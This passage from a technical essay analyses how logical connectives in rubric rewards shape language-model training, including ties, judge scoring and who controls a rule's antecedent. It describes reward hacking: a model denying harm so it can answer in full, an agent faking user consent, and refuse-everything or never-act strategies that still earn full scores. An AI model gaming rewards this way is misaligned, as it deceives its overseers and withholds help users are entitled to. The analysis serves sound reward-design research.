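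A flat region also harms training in a different way, by giving every reply in a group the same reward. No reply is then better than average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. The Łukasiewicz "and" gives 0 to any reply whose shortfalls add up to 1 or more, so an untrained model facing a long rubric could get only zeros. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same problem with its single all-or-nothing group, where about two thirds of the groups of sampled replies had identical rewards.

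If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum, the product and the Łukasiewicz "and" are the same function, and the only remaining choice is between an "and" and a sum. If a model meets each criterion with some probability, independently of the others, its expected reward under any of these "ands" is the product of those probabilities, so it has the product's gradient. As with the missing source earlier, improving the weakest criterion then raises the expected reward most, but improving any one criterion adds almost nothing when the model rarely meets several of them. With an equally weighted sum, the same improvement in any criterion raises the expected reward by the same amount.

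Yes-or-no verdicts also produce more ties. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how often a summed reward ranked a whole group of replies correctly. It did so for 75.3% of groups with a judge's graded scores and 31.4% with the same scores rounded to yes or no.

Their study also shows that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. A criterion counts for more when the gap between the judge's typical "yes" and "no" scores is wider, and that gap can vary greatly between criteria. But equalising the gaps lowered the 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it also magnified the noise in scores for criteria that were hard to judge. Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria a reply meets, so their results can't show whether a sum is the right goal.

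In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to summing verdicts because different patterns can get the same reward. They use a model from educational testing that treats the pattern as evidence about one underlying quality. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO across four sets of rubrics.

### Who controls the antecedent?

For the rule "if the request is harmful, the reply refuses", the effect of the implication formula depends on who decides whether a request is harmful. No experiment has compared the options for this rule, so most of what follows is reasoned from the formulas.

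Suppose a separate, fixed classifier reads only the request and gives it a harmfulness of 0.6. Training can't change that number, so it can raise the score only by raising the refusal value, c. The formulas differ in which increases in c they reward. Reichenbach rewards every increase up to 1. Łukasiewicz and the R-implications give the maximum score to any reply with c at 0.6 or above, while Kleene-Dienes gives the same minimum score to any reply with c at 0.4 or below. None of them penalises a refusal, so a model that refuses everything gets the maximum score. The developer needs another criterion, such as helpfulness, to penalise needless refusals.

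Suppose instead that the model being trained states whether a request is harmful before it replies, and the reward checks the reply against that statement. Calling the request harmful and refusing satisfies the rule, but so does calling it harmless and answering in full. If the reward also includes helpfulness, the second option will often score higher. Training could then teach the model to stop recognising harm while the rule's score stays perfect. Every implication formula gives both options a value of 1, so a different connective can't prevent this.

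The evidence for this danger comes from two experiments that did not involve judgements of harm. The image classifiers in the rotated-six experiment learned to deny the antecedent, and so did the language model that Richardson and colleagues trained on the plain if-then rule. A developer can avoid the problem by taking the antecedent from outside the model, as Calanzone and colleagues did with their known facts.

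Yuan and colleagues largely removed the antecedent instead. Their scoring models read the prompt and the final reply, so the language model's private conclusions about the request don't affect the reward. They made the change because judgements of intent are fragile. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. The newer policy mainly restricts replies that would make harm materially easier. The model can't satisfy that requirement by changing its assessment of the user, although it must still refuse when someone states a clear intention to cause harm.

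Other rules have antecedents that describe the model's own conduct, such as "if the agent deletes files, the user has confirmed". The agent makes this antecedent false by not deleting the files, which is usually what the developer wants when there is no confirmation. The remedies that protect a harm classifier would therefore be a mistake for this rule. With "deletes" at 0.6 and "confirmed" at 0.3, Kleene-Dienes discourages only the deletion. The Gödel R-implication, or any formula that blocks the gradient to the antecedent, raises only "the user has confirmed". An agent might raise that value by asking the user, but it might also learn to pester people for approval or to write summaries that make a vague answer look like consent. This argument, too, is based on the gradients.

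Avoidance can also go too far. An agent that never deletes anything satisfies the rule perfectly but cannot clear a disk, and a medical chatbot can satisfy "if the reply recommends a drug, it gives the correct dose" by never recommending one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the rest of the reward penalises leaving the recommendation out. The weighted sum in the medical study deducted less than one point for leaving out the key advice.
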